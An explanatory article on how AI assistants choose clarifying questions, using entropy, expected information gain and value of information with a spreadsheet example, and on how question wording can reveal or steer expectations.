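# How AI assistants choose clarifying questions, and whether the wording reveals what they expect to hear

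## Clarifying questions and the beliefs behind them

A clarifying question is one that an AI assistant asks to learn what the user wants, or what the facts are, before it answers or acts. Requests often leave something out, and the assistant then has to fill the gap itself or ask the user. Choosing the question is partly a mathematical problem, because some answers settle more than others. A user who hears the question may also learn, or think they have learned, what the assistant already considers likely.

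For example, a user might upload a file and write "clean up this spreadsheet". The assistant might give a probability of 0.5 to removing duplicate rows, 0.25 to fixing the formatting, 0.125 to correcting formulas and 0.125 to deleting empty rows. These illustrative figures assume that the user means exactly one of the four, but a real user might well want two of them, or something else.

The phrase "clean up" is realistic. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested coding assistants on programming tasks with the goal, a technical constraint or a precise term removed, and gives "clean up" as an example of the vague wording that causes the most trouble. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, wrote correct code on the first attempt for 6.71% of the tasks with a vague term. Once the researchers supplied the missing details, its success rate across all the tasks was 89.02%. Experts also leave out details.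 *Conversational Interaction for LLM-Based Clinical Text-to-SQL* (2026) studied a system that turns healthcare professionals' questions into database queries. The system asked for clarification on 24.8% of the questions that clinicians wrote themselves, compared with 1.8% of predefined, highly specified ones. The most common gap concerned which patients to include.

### Asking and its alternatives

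*Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) describes the usual sequence as identifying the ambiguity, asking for the missing information and then answering. An assistant that doesn't ask is guessing, because it acts on one reading without mentioning the others. For the spreadsheet, the best guess is to remove duplicates, which is wrong half the time by the assistant's own figures.

An assistant that refuses leaves the file unchanged and may say that the request is unclear. This does no damage, but the user still has to work out what was missing. An assistant that states its assumptions removes the duplicates and reports that it took "clean up" to mean this, so that the user can object. This works best when the user can easily undo the change. Asking a clarifying question before starting work leaves the choice to the user but requires an extra exchange.

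In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz lists "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" among OpenAI's guidelines for its models. The October 2025 version of the guidelines uses the request "clean up my desktop" as an example of when to ask (OpenAI, 2025).

Actual responses often combine these approaches. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) sorted models' responses into direct answers, refusals and clarifying questions, and allowed a response to fit several categories. "I removed the duplicates. Should I fix the formatting too?" would fit more than one, since it contains a guess about the duplicates and a clarifying question about the formatting.

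### What "prior" means for a language model

In the example, the assistant's prior is the set of probabilities it gives to the possible answers before it asks. A person's prior is roughly a degree of belief, but a language model may not store the number 0.5 anywhere as a belief.

A language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and multiplying these along a phrase yields the probability of the whole phrase. Different phrases can express the same reading, as "Remove the duplicates" and "dedupe the rows" do, so their probabilities should be added together. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's distribution over answers along these lines, treating answers with the same meaning as one. (In that paper, a "clarification" is an unambiguous rewriting of the request, not a question to the user.) A researcher can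 approximate the distribution by sending the same request many times and counting how often each reading occurs. If about half of the runs remove duplicates, the prior on that reading is about 0.5.

A researcher can also ask the model how likely each reading is. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) treats the numbers a model prints as separate from the probabilities with which it generates text, and the two may disagree. How well the printed number summarizes the model's belief seems to depend on the model. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers a model's underlying belief about a case from many of its responses, then measures how much predictive power remains when only one stated probability is available. For the best models, that one number retained over 90% of the predictive power. For weak models it retained significantly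 less, and the inferred belief itself was much less closely connected to what those models did.

Even an accurate probability doesn't show how much new evidence would change the model's belief. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) established beliefs in nine open models in different ways, such as through a list of observations, a summary of them or a stated rate, and then added the same new evidence in each case. Models with 8 to 12 billion parameters gave a summary about as much weight as a few dozen written-out observations, whether it reported 8 observations or 64. Two assistants that both give duplicates a probability of 0.5 might therefore change that probability by different amounts after a vague reply such as "mostly the repeated stuff, I think".

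A prior also covers only the readings that the model can produce. Tang and colleagues illustrate this with the question of who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*. The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one, but a model with information about only one of the films can give only one answer. Tang and colleagues call the full set of valid answers "world ambiguity" and the part that a given model can reach "model ambiguity". The spreadsheet user might want customers' names removed before sharing the file. If the assistant never produces that reading, its prior will be spread over the other four, and it may look fairly confident while missing what the user meant.

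Saying that an assistant "believes" duplicates are the most likely problem is therefore useful shorthand for a statement about its outputs, and it leaves open what happens inside the model.

### Measuring the uncertainty

Entropy measures, in bits, how uncertain a set of probabilities is. Claude Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, defined it as

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th possibility and the sum runs over all of them. Each possibility contributes its probability multiplied by log₂(1/p), a quantity that grows as the possibility becomes less likely.

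| Reading of "clean up" | Probability p | log₂(1/p) | Contribution in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove duplicates | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Fix formatting | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Correct formulas | 0.125 | 3 | 0.375 |
| Delete empty rows | 0.125 | 3 | 0.375 |
| Total | 1 | | 1.75 |

The entropy of the assistant's prior is 1.75 bits. It would be 0 if the assistant were certain of one reading, and 2 bits, the maximum, if it thought all four readings equally likely.

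Shannon derived the formula from three requirements for a measure of uncertainty. It should change smoothly with the probabilities, and it should rise with the number of possibilities when all are equally likely. It should also give the same total when someone breaks one choice into successive choices, with each later choice weighted by how often it arises. Only this formula, up to the choice of unit, meets all three. The spreadsheet example illustrates the third requirement. The user is equally likely to want duplicates removed or not, so that choice has an entropy of 1 bit. Half the time the answer is no, and the remaining three readings then have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, with an entropy of 1.5 bits. The total is 1 + 0.5 × 1.5, which is again 1.75 bits.

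The figure is also the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to find out what the user wants. Shannon encoded four letters with these same probabilities as 0, 10, 110 and 111. If 0 stands for yes and 1 for no, the code becomes a series of questions. The assistant asks about duplicates, then about formatting if the answer is no, then about formulas if the answer is no again. A user who wants duplicates removed answers once, a user who wants the formatting fixed answers twice, and everyone else answers three times, for an average of 1.75 answers.

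A natural way to score a question is by its expected information gain, the average amount by which its answer would reduce entropy. But this score doesn't account for consequences. If formatting had a probability of 0.5 and duplicates 0.25, the entropy would be the same, even though a mistaken deletion can lose data and a mistaken font can't. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about a request for an image of a family at breakfast. The assistant could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of. Both questions would resolve something, but if the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the table probably matters more.

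### Forms of question

The assistant can ask its question in several forms. A polar question calls for yes or no: "Do you want duplicate rows removed?" A multiple-choice question offers a list: "Should I remove duplicates, fix the formatting, correct the formulas or delete empty rows?" An open question lets the user answer in their own words: "What would you like cleaned up?"

The forms differ in how much work they require from the user. Pranav M R and colleagues describe an earlier design assistant that switches between binary, multiple-choice and free-response questions for this reason, adapting as the user answers or rejects them. The forms also differ in how much of the prior they reveal. The polar question names one reading. The multiple-choice question names all four but not their probabilities, though a user may suspect that the order means something. The open question names none,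 and is the only one that directly invites the user to mention customers' names, the reading the assistant had missed.

### Two meanings of "balanced"

People may call a question balanced in two different senses. A question is evenly split if the asker thinks yes and no are about equally likely, and it is neutrally worded if nothing in the wording suggests which answer the asker expects or wants. An even split depends on the asker's prior, so readers can't detect it from the sentence alone. Neutral wording depends only on the sentence and how listeners take it.

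The question about duplicates can be even-split without being leading, or leading without being even-split. A leading question is one whose wording suggests or presupposes an answer, such as "You want the duplicates removed, don't you?" At a prior of 0.5, even this version is an even-split question, because the wording doesn't change how likely the assistant considers each answer.

Now suppose the assistant keeps the plain wording, "Do you want duplicate rows removed?", but the user has mentioned that the file combines two copies of the same mailing list. The probability of duplicates rises to, say, 0.95. The wording is as neutral as before, but yes and no are far from equally likely. Rewording the question would not change that, so the assistant would have to ask about something else to get an even split.

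A question can also be more or less neutral. Even the plain question mentions only removing the rows, not keeping them. "Should I remove the duplicate rows or keep them?" mentions both options, though one still has to come first.

### Disclosure by selection and by wording

An assistant's choice of question and its wording can both reveal its prior beliefs. If it asks about duplicates and never mentions empty rows, the user may conclude that it thinks duplicates are the likelier problem. What the user can safely infer depends on how the assistant chooses its questions. An assistant that tries to split the possibilities evenly would ask about duplicates because it gives them a probability of 0.5, while one that checks its most likely interpretation would ask about them because it considers no other interpretation more likely.

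Wording can reveal what an assistant expects even when the subject of the question stays the same. "Do you want duplicate rows removed?" and "You want the duplicates removed, don't you?" ask about the same fact, but only the second suggests that the assistant expects a yes. "Which of the duplicates should I delete?" is stronger still, because it presupposes that some will be deleted. Neutral wording removes these cues, but the user can still tell from the choice of question that duplicates came up.

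A direct answer is weak evidence that an assistant is sure of what the user meant. Su and Cardie found that most of the models they tested, which are now old, correctly labelled ambiguous questions as ambiguous, often 60–80% of the time, when told to judge them, though the same models also labelled many unambiguous questions as ambiguous. When they simply had to respond, even the models that asked most often included a clarifying question in only about 5% of responses to ambiguous questions. The gap persists in a newer model. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), two human annotators judged that at least 96% of a set of vague requests called for a question, but Qwen3.5-27B, without special prompting, asked in 2% of cases or fewer. The annotators could see the complete version of each request, which must have made the missing details easier to notice.

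A clarifying question can show users what the assistant is considering, which lets them correct it early. A user who only wanted consistent date formats learns from a question about duplicates that the assistant is considering deleting rows, and can rule that out before it happens. But the wording may also mislead. A model might write "don't you?" because the phrase is common in its training text, even when it considers both answers equally likely, and the user would then think it more confident than it is.

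A leading question may also steer the user. A person with no settled view about the duplicates might agree to remove them because the question made removal sound normal. The assistant would then treat the yes as information about what the user wants, even though its own wording helped produce that answer. OpenAI's rules forbid a model from steering users to pursue its own agenda, and they list selective emphasis as a possible way of doing so, but a leading question can influence an answer even when the model has no agenda.

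Users may find it hard to resist the answer a clarifying question suggests. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which clarifying questions could increase users' trust and confidence in a system while demanding more mental effort. A user who trusts the system and wants to finish quickly seems more likely to accept the suggested answer, though findings about trust and effort are not direct evidence that users do this.

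## How much a question is worth, and when an even split is best

In the spreadsheet example, the assistant starts with 1.75 bits of uncertainty about what "clean up" means. One question could remove all of it and another almost none. Before asking, the assistant can calculate the expected fall in bits, which is the EIG, or estimate how much the answer would improve its decision, which is the value of information. When users answer reliably, an even-split question has the highest EIG of any yes/no question, but it can be worth less than a very lopsided question if one kind of mistake is much worse than another.

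### Two ways to calculate expected information gain

How much the assistant learns depends on the answer. Suppose it asks "Is it duplicates?" and the user answers truthfully. A yes would leave no uncertainty, a fall of 1.75 bits. A no would leave the 1.5 bits calculated earlier, a fall of only 0.25. The assistant thinks the two answers equally likely, so the average fall is 1 bit. This average is the question's EIG:

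EIG = H(intent) − Σ p(answer) × H(intent | answer)

H(intent) is the entropy of the prior, and H(intent | answer) is the entropy that remains after a particular answer.

The measure comes from the statistician Dennis Lindley, whose *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956) used Shannon's entropy to compare experiments meant to gain knowledge rather than reach a decision. A clarifying question is a small experiment of this kind. The assistant chooses the question, observes the reply and updates its probabilities for what the user wants.

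A question never raises the expected entropy, which is the average over all the possible answers, but a single answer can leave the assistant less certain than before. If duplicates had a probability of 0.9 and the other three readings shared the remaining 0.1 equally, the entropy would be 0.63 bits. If the user said no to duplicates, three equally likely readings would remain, and the entropy would rise to 1.58 bits. The assistant would have learned that the reading it thought most likely was wrong, which is useful, but it would be further from knowing what to do.

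There is a second way to calculate the same number. It follows from Shannon's requirement that breaking a choice into successive choices shouldn't change the total uncertainty. Someone who is going to learn both the intent and the answer faces the same total in either order:

H(intent) + Σ p(intent) × H(answer | intent) = H(answer) + Σ p(answer) × H(intent | answer)

Rearranging this gives

EIG = H(answer) − Σ p(intent) × H(answer | intent)

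The first term measures how unpredictable the answer is. The second measures how unpredictable it would still be if the assistant already knew what the user wanted. The difference is how much the answer reveals about the intent, which information theory calls the mutual information between the two (*Optimal experimental design*, 2024). This form is often more practical for a language model. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) relies on the model's uncertainty about answers because the range of things a user might mean is much more complicated than the range of answers.

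For the spreadsheet, three possible yes/no questions compare as follows.

| Question | Probability of yes | Entropy after yes | Entropy after no | EIG in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it duplicates? | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Is it duplicates or formatting? | 0.75 | 0.92 | 1 | 0.81 |
| Is it empty rows? | 0.125 | 0 | 1.38 | 0.54 |

The open question "What would you like cleaned up?" has an EIG of 1.75 bits if the user replies with exactly one of the four readings, because that leaves no uncertainty. A multiple-choice question that lists all four has the same EIG. A vague reply to the open question would give the assistant less information.

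### Why an even split is best for reliable answers

Suppose that each reading has a definite answer to the question and that the user gives it. Anyone who knew the intent could then predict the answer with certainty, so the second term in the second formula is zero. The EIG is simply the entropy of the answer. If p is the probability of a yes, this is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The slope of this curve is log₂((1 − p)/p). It is positive when p is below 0.5, zero at 0.5 and negative above it, so the curve rises to a single peak of 1 bit at 0.5. The curve is also symmetrical, so the best yes/no question is the one whose probability of a yes is closest to 0.5. "Is it duplicates?" has a probability of exactly 0.5, so no other yes/no question about the spreadsheet can beat it.

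The same reasoning applies to questions with more options. A question with four options can yield at most 2 bits, and only when the assistant considers all four equally likely.

The curve is fairly flat near an even split. A 60–40 split yields 0.97 bits and a 70–30 split yields 0.88, so an assistant loses little by misjudging its probabilities slightly. The loss becomes serious when one answer is much more likely than the other. In the mailing-list case, where the probability of a yes is 0.95, "Do you want duplicate rows removed?" yields only 0.29 bits.

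These estimates are the assistant's own and are only as good as its prior. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) notes that the method's effectiveness depends on how well the model matches reality, and that a simple rule of thumb can work better when an accurate model can't be built. If nine in ten people who write "clean up this spreadsheet" want duplicates removed, asking whether they do will usually just confirm the common case, even if the assistant thought both answers were equally likely.

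### Irrelevant questions and unreliable answers

A question can have evenly split answers and still be useless. For example, the assistant could ask whether the user created the file on an even-numbered date. The answer has about 1 bit of entropy, but it would have just as much if the assistant already knew what the user wanted, so the assistant would learn nothing about the task and the EIG is zero.

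Choudhury and colleagues give made-up but plausible figures for a less extreme case, a game in which the assistant has to guess a person's identity. The answer to "Is this person European?" has an entropy of 0.97 bits, of which 0.17 would remain if the assistant knew who the person was, so the EIG is 0.80. The answer to "Does this person prefer thrash metal over death metal?" has an entropy of 0.89 bits, but 0.88 would remain even if the assistant knew who the person was, because few people's views on the matter are known. The EIG is therefore only 0.01. An assistant that looked only for evenly split answers would rate the two questions almost equally.

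Users' mistakes also reduce how much information a question yields. Suppose the user gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, whether the truth is yes or no. Even someone who knew the user's intent would then have h(0.1) = 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the reply, so an even-split question would yield 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. The even split is still best if every question has the same error rate. *Collaborative 20 Questions for Target Localization* (Tsiligkaridis, Sadler and Hero, 2013) gives a general formula for the yield under any pattern of errors, and the yield is highest at an even split whenever mistakes are equally common in both directions.

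But error rates may differ between questions. "Is it empty rows?" yields 0.54 bits if users always answer it correctly, slightly more than an even-split question with 10% errors. So a question users can answer at a glance may be better than a more evenly split one they have to think about. Tsiligkaridis and colleagues also model human helpers whose accuracy falls as the search narrows, because fine distinctions are harder for people to judge.

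When answers are unreliable, it can make sense to ask the same question twice. After a yes to "Is it duplicates?" from a user who answers wrongly 10% of the time, the probability of duplicates is 0.9. No other yes/no question about the four readings comes closer to an even split, so the best next step is to ask about duplicates again, for another 0.21 bits. This only works if errors in the two answers are independent. A user who misunderstood "duplicates" the first time will probably misunderstand it again.

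### Users who say yes too often

The even-split rule changes when errors mostly go in one direction. Imagine a user who always says yes when the true answer is yes, but also says yes half the time when the true answer is no. The figure of one half is only an illustration, chosen to make the arithmetic simple. If p is the probability that the true answer is yes, the assistant hears a no with probability (1 − p)/2. The EIG is

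h((1 − p)/2) − (1 − p)

The second term accounts for users whose true answer is no. They respond like a coin toss, which adds 1 bit of noise. A question with a higher p produces that noise less often. The EIG is highest at p = 0.6, where the assistant expects to hear yes four times as often as no. It is 0.322 bits there, compared with 0.311 for an even split.

This is enough to change which question about the spreadsheet is best. The true answer to "Is it duplicates or empty rows?" is yes with probability 0.625. With a reliable user, that question yields 0.95 bits, less than the 1 bit from "Is it duplicates?" With the agreeable user, it yields 0.321 bits, but that is only about 3% more than "Is it duplicates?" yields.

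Misreading the answer is a bigger problem. The assistant can rely on a no from the agreeable user, but a yes to "Is it duplicates?" only raises the probability of duplicates from one half to two thirds. An assistant that treats the yes as conclusive will be wrong a third of the time, and will then delete rows the user wanted to keep or leave the real problem alone.

The direction of the question also matters with the agreeable user. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that the user wants to keep a header row. With a reliable user, "Should I keep the header?" and "Should I remove the header?" each yield 0.97 bits. With the agreeable user, the first yields 0.322 bits and the second 0.281. An assistant that allowed for agreeable users would therefore tend to ask questions it expected them to answer with yes, so the direction of its questions would be a clue to its prior.

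### How many questions it takes

The parlour game Twenty Questions can be used to study whole sequences of questions. One player thinks of an object and the other identifies it by asking yes/no questions. Since a truthful answer yields at most 1 bit, no strategy can take fewer than H questions on average, where H is the entropy of the questioner's prior. The best strategy always averages fewer than H + 1 questions.

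Huffman coding finds that strategy. It merges the two least likely possibilities, adds their probabilities, and repeats until one group remains. The questions then split these groups in reverse order. For the spreadsheet, formulas and empty rows merge first, then formatting joins them, then duplicates. This gives the same series of questions as Shannon's code, and the average number of questions equals the entropy because every probability is a power of one half. With two readings at 0.95 and 0.05, the entropy is 0.29 bits, but the questioner still has to ask one question.

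In Twenty Questions, the questioner finishes by naming the object and hearing a yes. Huffman coding leaves this step out, so a questioner who has heard no to duplicates, formatting and formulas infers that the problem is empty rows without asking. *Twenty Questions Games Always End With Yes* (Gill and Wu, 2010) proves that the lowest possible average number of questions still lies between H and H + 1 when the last answer has to be yes. For the spreadsheet, the extra question raises the average from 1.75 to 1.875.

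Asking the user to confirm the last remaining reading seems worthwhile, because the assistant's list of readings may be incomplete. A user who wants customers' names removed would say no to all four readings. Without the last question, the assistant would start deleting empty rows.

Gill and Wu also studied games with four possibilities that have to end with a yes. They found that checking the possibilities individually, starting with the most likely, is never slower on average than first dividing them into two pairs, whatever the probabilities. For the spreadsheet, checking individually takes an average of 1.875 questions and dividing into pairs takes 2.25. Even when all four are equally likely, so that dividing them into pairs is an exact even split, the two strategies tie at 2.5. The natural choice of asking about the most likely reading first can therefore also be efficient.

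When there are many possibilities, Huffman coding can produce awkward questions, such as "Is it item 3, 8, 17 or 40?" In *Twenty (simple) questions*, Dagan, Filmus and colleagues (2017) studied questioners who can ask only simple questions about an ordered list. Suppose a user wants an old version of a file restored, and the assistant gives Tuesday's version a probability of 98% and Monday's and Wednesday's 1% each. If the assistant can only ask whether the version is earlier than some day, it nearly always needs two questions to establish that the user wants Tuesday's, whereas "Is it Tuesday's?" is nearly always enough on its own.

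Always asking the "earlier than" question with the most even split guarantees an average of at most H + 2 questions. Dagan and colleagues lowered this to H + 1 by having the questioner ask directly about any single possibility with a probability above 0.3, even if an "earlier than" question would give a more even split.

*The entropy of lies* (Dagan, Filmus and colleagues, 2018) shows that if the other player in a guessing game may answer falsely up to k times, the best strategy takes roughly H + kH₂ questions, where H₂ = Σ p log₂ log₂(1/p). With 1,024 equally likely objects, H is 10 and H₂ is about 3.3, so each permitted lie adds roughly three questions. If a user may have misread one question, an assistant can't make up for it by asking just one more, because any of the answers could be the wrong one.

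### Choosing one question at a time or planning ahead

Choosing the question with the highest EIG at each turn is a greedy strategy, and it doesn't always produce the best sequence. Suppose the spreadsheet user will answer exactly two questions. A greedy assistant asks about duplicates first. If the answer is yes, it has nothing left to ask. If the answer is no, it asks about formatting, and after another no it still can't tell formulas from empty rows. On average, it gains 1.5 bits from its two questions.

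An assistant that planned ahead could ask "Is it duplicates or formatting?" and "Is it duplicates or formulas?" Two yeses mean duplicates, yes then no means formatting, no then yes means formulas, and two noes mean empty rows. The first question has an EIG of only 0.81 bits, but the pair gains the full 1.75 bits. The assistant could send both in one message because the second question doesn't depend on the first answer. The greedy strategy still needs fewer questions on average, 1.75 compared with the 2 that the planned pair always takes.

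Rainforth and colleagues describe the greedy approach as slightly suboptimal because it doesn't account for how the current question affects what later ones can reveal. The alternative is to choose the policy that maximizes total EIG, where a policy is a rule for picking each question based on the answers so far.

In some problems, choosing the best single question each time also gives the lowest expected entropy at the end. Jedynak, Frazier and Sznitman (2012) proved this in *Twenty questions with noise* for a search for a hidden location in which answers may be wrong. The result holds because the searcher can ask about any region, and so can always divide the remaining probability in the best proportion. This isn't always possible with "clean up", because its individual readings can't be subdivided, and after a yes to duplicates there is nothing left to divide.

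When only certain questions are available, greedy questioning can take considerably more questions than the best plan. *A Tight Analysis of Greedy Yields Subexponential Time Approximation* (2019) shows that, for n equally likely possibilities, if the best plan takes C questions on average, the greedy one takes at most a constant multiple of C × log n / log C. This guarantee is weakest when the best plan is short, which is also when a user would notice the extra questions most.

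Looking one step ahead fails completely when two answers are useful only in combination. Suppose an assistant should convert the dates in a file only if the sender and the recipient use different conventions. Each is equally likely to use the American or the European one, independently of the other. Learning only one person's convention leaves the chance that conversion is needed at 50%. Each question therefore has zero EIG about whether to convert, and a greedy assistant would see no reason to ask either, even though the two answers together would settle it. *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (2010) shows that a family of greedy rules can perform badly, including rules based on the value of information. Rules in this family judge a question only by how its answer would change the probabilities of the possible decisions.

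### Guarding against the worst case

An average can hide a few users who have to answer many questions. Asking about duplicates, then formatting, then formulas takes three questions for a user who wants the formulas corrected, while dividing the four readings into pairs never takes more than two. *Game of Thought* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026) proves that when every yes/no question is allowed, repeatedly halving 2ᵏ possibilities takes exactly k questions, and no other strategy can guarantee fewer. This rule divides the readings by number, while the EIG rule divides them by probability. The two agree only when all the readings are equally likely.

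Cui and colleagues assume an opponent picks the item to make the questioner's task as long as possible. Ordinary users don't do this, but the assumption protects an assistant whose probabilities may be wrong.

A fixed order of questions can be a weakness against such an opponent. In one of their examples, there are three items (*Oppenheimer*, Alan Turing and *A Beautiful Mind*) and three available questions, each of which singles out one item. If the order is fixed, the opponent can always choose an item that requires a second question. If the questioner picks the first question at random, one question is enough a third of the time, and the average number of questions falls from 2 to 5/3.

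They also allow for unequal stakes. If each question carries a penalty of 3 when the first item is the right one, and 2 when either of the others is, choosing the opening question at random with equal chances gives a worst-case average total penalty of 5. Opening with the question that singles out the first item three quarters of the time reduces this to 3.75.

### The value of information

The number of bits a fact carries doesn't depend on how important it is. Ronald Howard made this objection in *Information Value Theory* (1966), reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984). By Shannon's measure, losing all your assets in the stock market and having whale steak for supper carry the same information if they are equally probable.

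Howard considered a company bidding for a contract. The company's own cost is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and its competitors' lowest bid anywhere from 0 to 2. The second range is twice as wide, so the two uncertainties differ by only 1 bit. Yet learning the lowest competing bid would raise the company's expected profit by 27/96, and learning its own cost would raise it by only 1/96. The company can work out exactly how much to charge if it knows the competing bid, whereas knowing its own cost changes its best bid only slightly.

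The value of information compares the best decision available now with the best decision after an answer. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to assistants that have to choose between asking and acting. Let b stand for the assistant's current probabilities and U(intent, action) for how good an action is if the user has a particular intent. The value of acting now is the expected result of the best action:

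V(b) = max over actions of Σ b(intent) × U(intent, action)

If b_y stands for the probabilities after answer y, the value of a question is

VoI = Σ p(y) × V(b_y) − V(b)

The assistant subtracts a penalty for asking from each question's value and picks the question with the highest result. If no result is above zero, it stops asking and acts.

As long as the assistant interprets answers correctly, a question's value of information (VoI) can't be negative, because the assistant could ignore the answer and do what it was going to do anyway. The VoI is zero when every possible answer would lead to the same action. The assistant then has no practical reason to ask the question, however many bits of information the answer would carry.

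EIG is a special case of this formula. Suppose the assistant's only action is to state a probability for each reading, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true one. Its best expected score is minus the entropy, so for the spreadsheet it would be −1.75 before asking about duplicates and −0.75 afterwards. The improvement is 1, the same as the EIG. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) sets out this connection, which *Optimal experimental design* credits to José Bernardo's work in 1979. The connection justifies EIG for an assistant that mainly needs accurate probabilities, but most users want the assistant to get something done.

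The two measures can differ even when all mistakes are equally bad. Suppose the assistant may ask one question about the spreadsheet and must then choose one reading. "Is it formatting?" and "Is it duplicates or formatting?" both have an EIG of 0.81 bits. After the first, the assistant will choose correctly 75% of the time, because the answer separates the two most likely readings. After the second, it will choose correctly only 62.5% of the time, because a yes doesn't separate those two. "Is it empty rows?" also results in a correct choice 62.5% of the time, though its EIG is only 0.54 bits.

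The gap can be much larger when many intents call for the same action. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) gives an example with n equally likely causes of a problem and one test for each. All but the last cause require the same response. Each test has a 1-in-n chance of being positive, so a questioner trying to identify the cause has no reason to prefer one over another and may need n/2 tests on average. But testing for the last cause is enough to choose the right response. With 100 causes, that means one test instead of about 50.

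### A lopsided question that is worth asking

Suppose a user asks an assistant to free up space, and the assistant finds a folder of old files. It estimates a 5% chance that the user still needs them. In arbitrary units, the user would lose 100 if the assistant deleted needed files, 10 if it kept unneeded ones, and 1 if it asked a question.

| Action | Cost if needed (5%) | Cost if not needed (95%) | Expected cost |
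|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 100 | 0 | 5 |
| Keep | 0 | 10 | 9.5 |

If the assistant doesn't ask, its best choice is to delete the files, with an expected loss of 5. A truthful answer would let it choose correctly in either case and reduce that loss to zero. The question is therefore worth 5, or 4 after subtracting the loss of 1 from asking, although its expected information gain is only 0.29 bits.

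Now suppose the assistant also has to choose between two date formats and thinks the user is equally likely to want either. This even-split question has an EIG of 1 bit, more than three times that of the previous example. But if a wrong guess has a loss of only 1, guessing has an expected loss of 0.5. An answer would save that 0.5, which is less than the loss of 1 from asking, so the assistant should pick a format without asking.

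The question about the files is worth most when there is about a 9% chance that the user needs them. If p is that probability, the question is worth 100p or 10(1 − p), whichever is smaller. The two are equal when p is 1/11, and the question is then worth about 9.1. At that point, deleting and keeping the files are equally good choices, although the assistant is fairly sure that the user doesn't need them. At 50%, the answer provides a full bit of information, but the question is worth only 5 because the assistant would keep the files anyway to be safe. That is the same as its value at 5%. If the two mistakes were equally bad, the question would be worth most at an even split.

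Users rarely state these losses, so an assistant has to estimate them. In this example, a rough estimate would be enough. If there is a 5% chance that the files are needed, asking is worthwhile as long as the loss from a wrong deletion is greater than 20. With the original values, asking is worthwhile whenever that chance is between 1% and 90%.

A question's value also depends on how reliably the user answers and which way the question is phrased. Take the agreeable user again, who says yes half the time when the true answer is no. If the assistant asks "Can I delete these files?", this user will wrongly agree in half of the cases where the files are needed. The expected loss falls from 5 to 2.5, so the question is still worth 2.5. If the assistant asks "Do you still need these files?", the same user will wrongly say yes for half of the unneeded files. A yes is then barely enough reason to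 keep the files, and the question is worth 0.25, too little to justify asking.

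## What a question tells the person who is asked

The assistant with the spreadsheet could ask "Is it duplicates?" or "Is it something other than duplicates?" A yes to one means the same as a no to the other, so the assistant learns the same amount from either question. But the user hears only one, and may take the choice of wording as a sign of what the assistant already thinks.

### Two wordings with the same expected information gain

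"Is it duplicates?" has an EIG of 1 bit. Asking "Is it something other than duplicates?" instead swaps the meanings of "yes" and "no", so "yes" leaves 1.5 bits of uncertainty and "no" leaves none. The two answers are still equally likely, so the EIG is still 1 bit.

This also holds when the split is uneven. The entropy curve for a yes/no answer is symmetrical, so in the mailing-list case, where duplicates have a probability of 0.95, both wordings yield 0.29 bits. The value of information is also the same, because the same fact leads the assistant to the same probabilities and the same best action, whether the wording makes the user's answer "yes" or "no".

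The wording matters when a user's mistakes depend on it. This was true of the agreeable user, for whom it mattered whether the assistant asked about keeping the header or removing it. If users answer both versions equally reliably, both provide the same expected information, so the choice must depend on something else, such as brevity, politeness, habit or what the asker expects to hear.

Two yes-or-no questions can have the same possible answers and still not be interchangeable, as van Rooy and Šafářová show in *On Polar Questions*. "Will you marry me?" is a proposal, while "Will you marry me or not?" makes the speaker sound indifferent to the outcome. A standard theory in linguistics doesn't distinguish these forms, because it treats the meaning of a question as the set of its possible answers. It gives "Is Luke right?", "Is Luke not right?" and "Is Luke right or is Luke not right?" the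 same meaning.

### Information equivalence

Psychologists met the same issue in research on framing, where people judge minced beef more favourably if it is labelled "75% lean" instead of "25% fat". Researchers had long treated this difference as irrational because the two labels are logically equivalent, meaning that neither can be true without the other. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames*, argued that the difference is irrational only if the labels meet a stricter condition, information equivalence, which requires that a listener can't infer anything relevant to the decision from the speaker's choice between them.

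*Framing Effects and Rationality* restates the argument. Suppose a speaker is more likely to choose the first of two descriptions when some background fact is true. Then the fact is more probable to a listener who hears the first description than to one who hears the second. The speaker doesn't have to intend this or even notice it.

Sher and McKenzie tested speakers by asking people to roll a die six times and describe the result. Some had a die with five black sides and one white, and others had the reverse. When black and white each came up three times, 83% of the people whose die had one black side described the result by how often black came up, compared with 36% of those whose die had five. People tended to mention whichever colour had come up more often than expected.

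Listeners seem to pick up on this. In another experiment, researchers gave participants a full glass of water and an empty one, and asked them to pour water from one to the other and hand over either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup". Participants handed over the glass that had started full more often when asked for a half-empty cup. Follow-up questionnaires showed that they hadn't realized the experiment was about how they interpreted the phrase.

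Such inferences can be enough to change a judgment. Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects*, told some people that a basketball player had made 40% of his shots and others that he had missed 60%. On a scale from 0 to 10, the first group rated him 4.93 and the second 3.42. Other participants read one of the two descriptions and estimated how a typical player performs. The researchers gave each estimate to a new person, who read both that the player had made 40% and that he had missed 60%. These new participants rated him 5.50 if their estimate came from someone who had read "made" and 4.46 if it came from someone who had read "missed".

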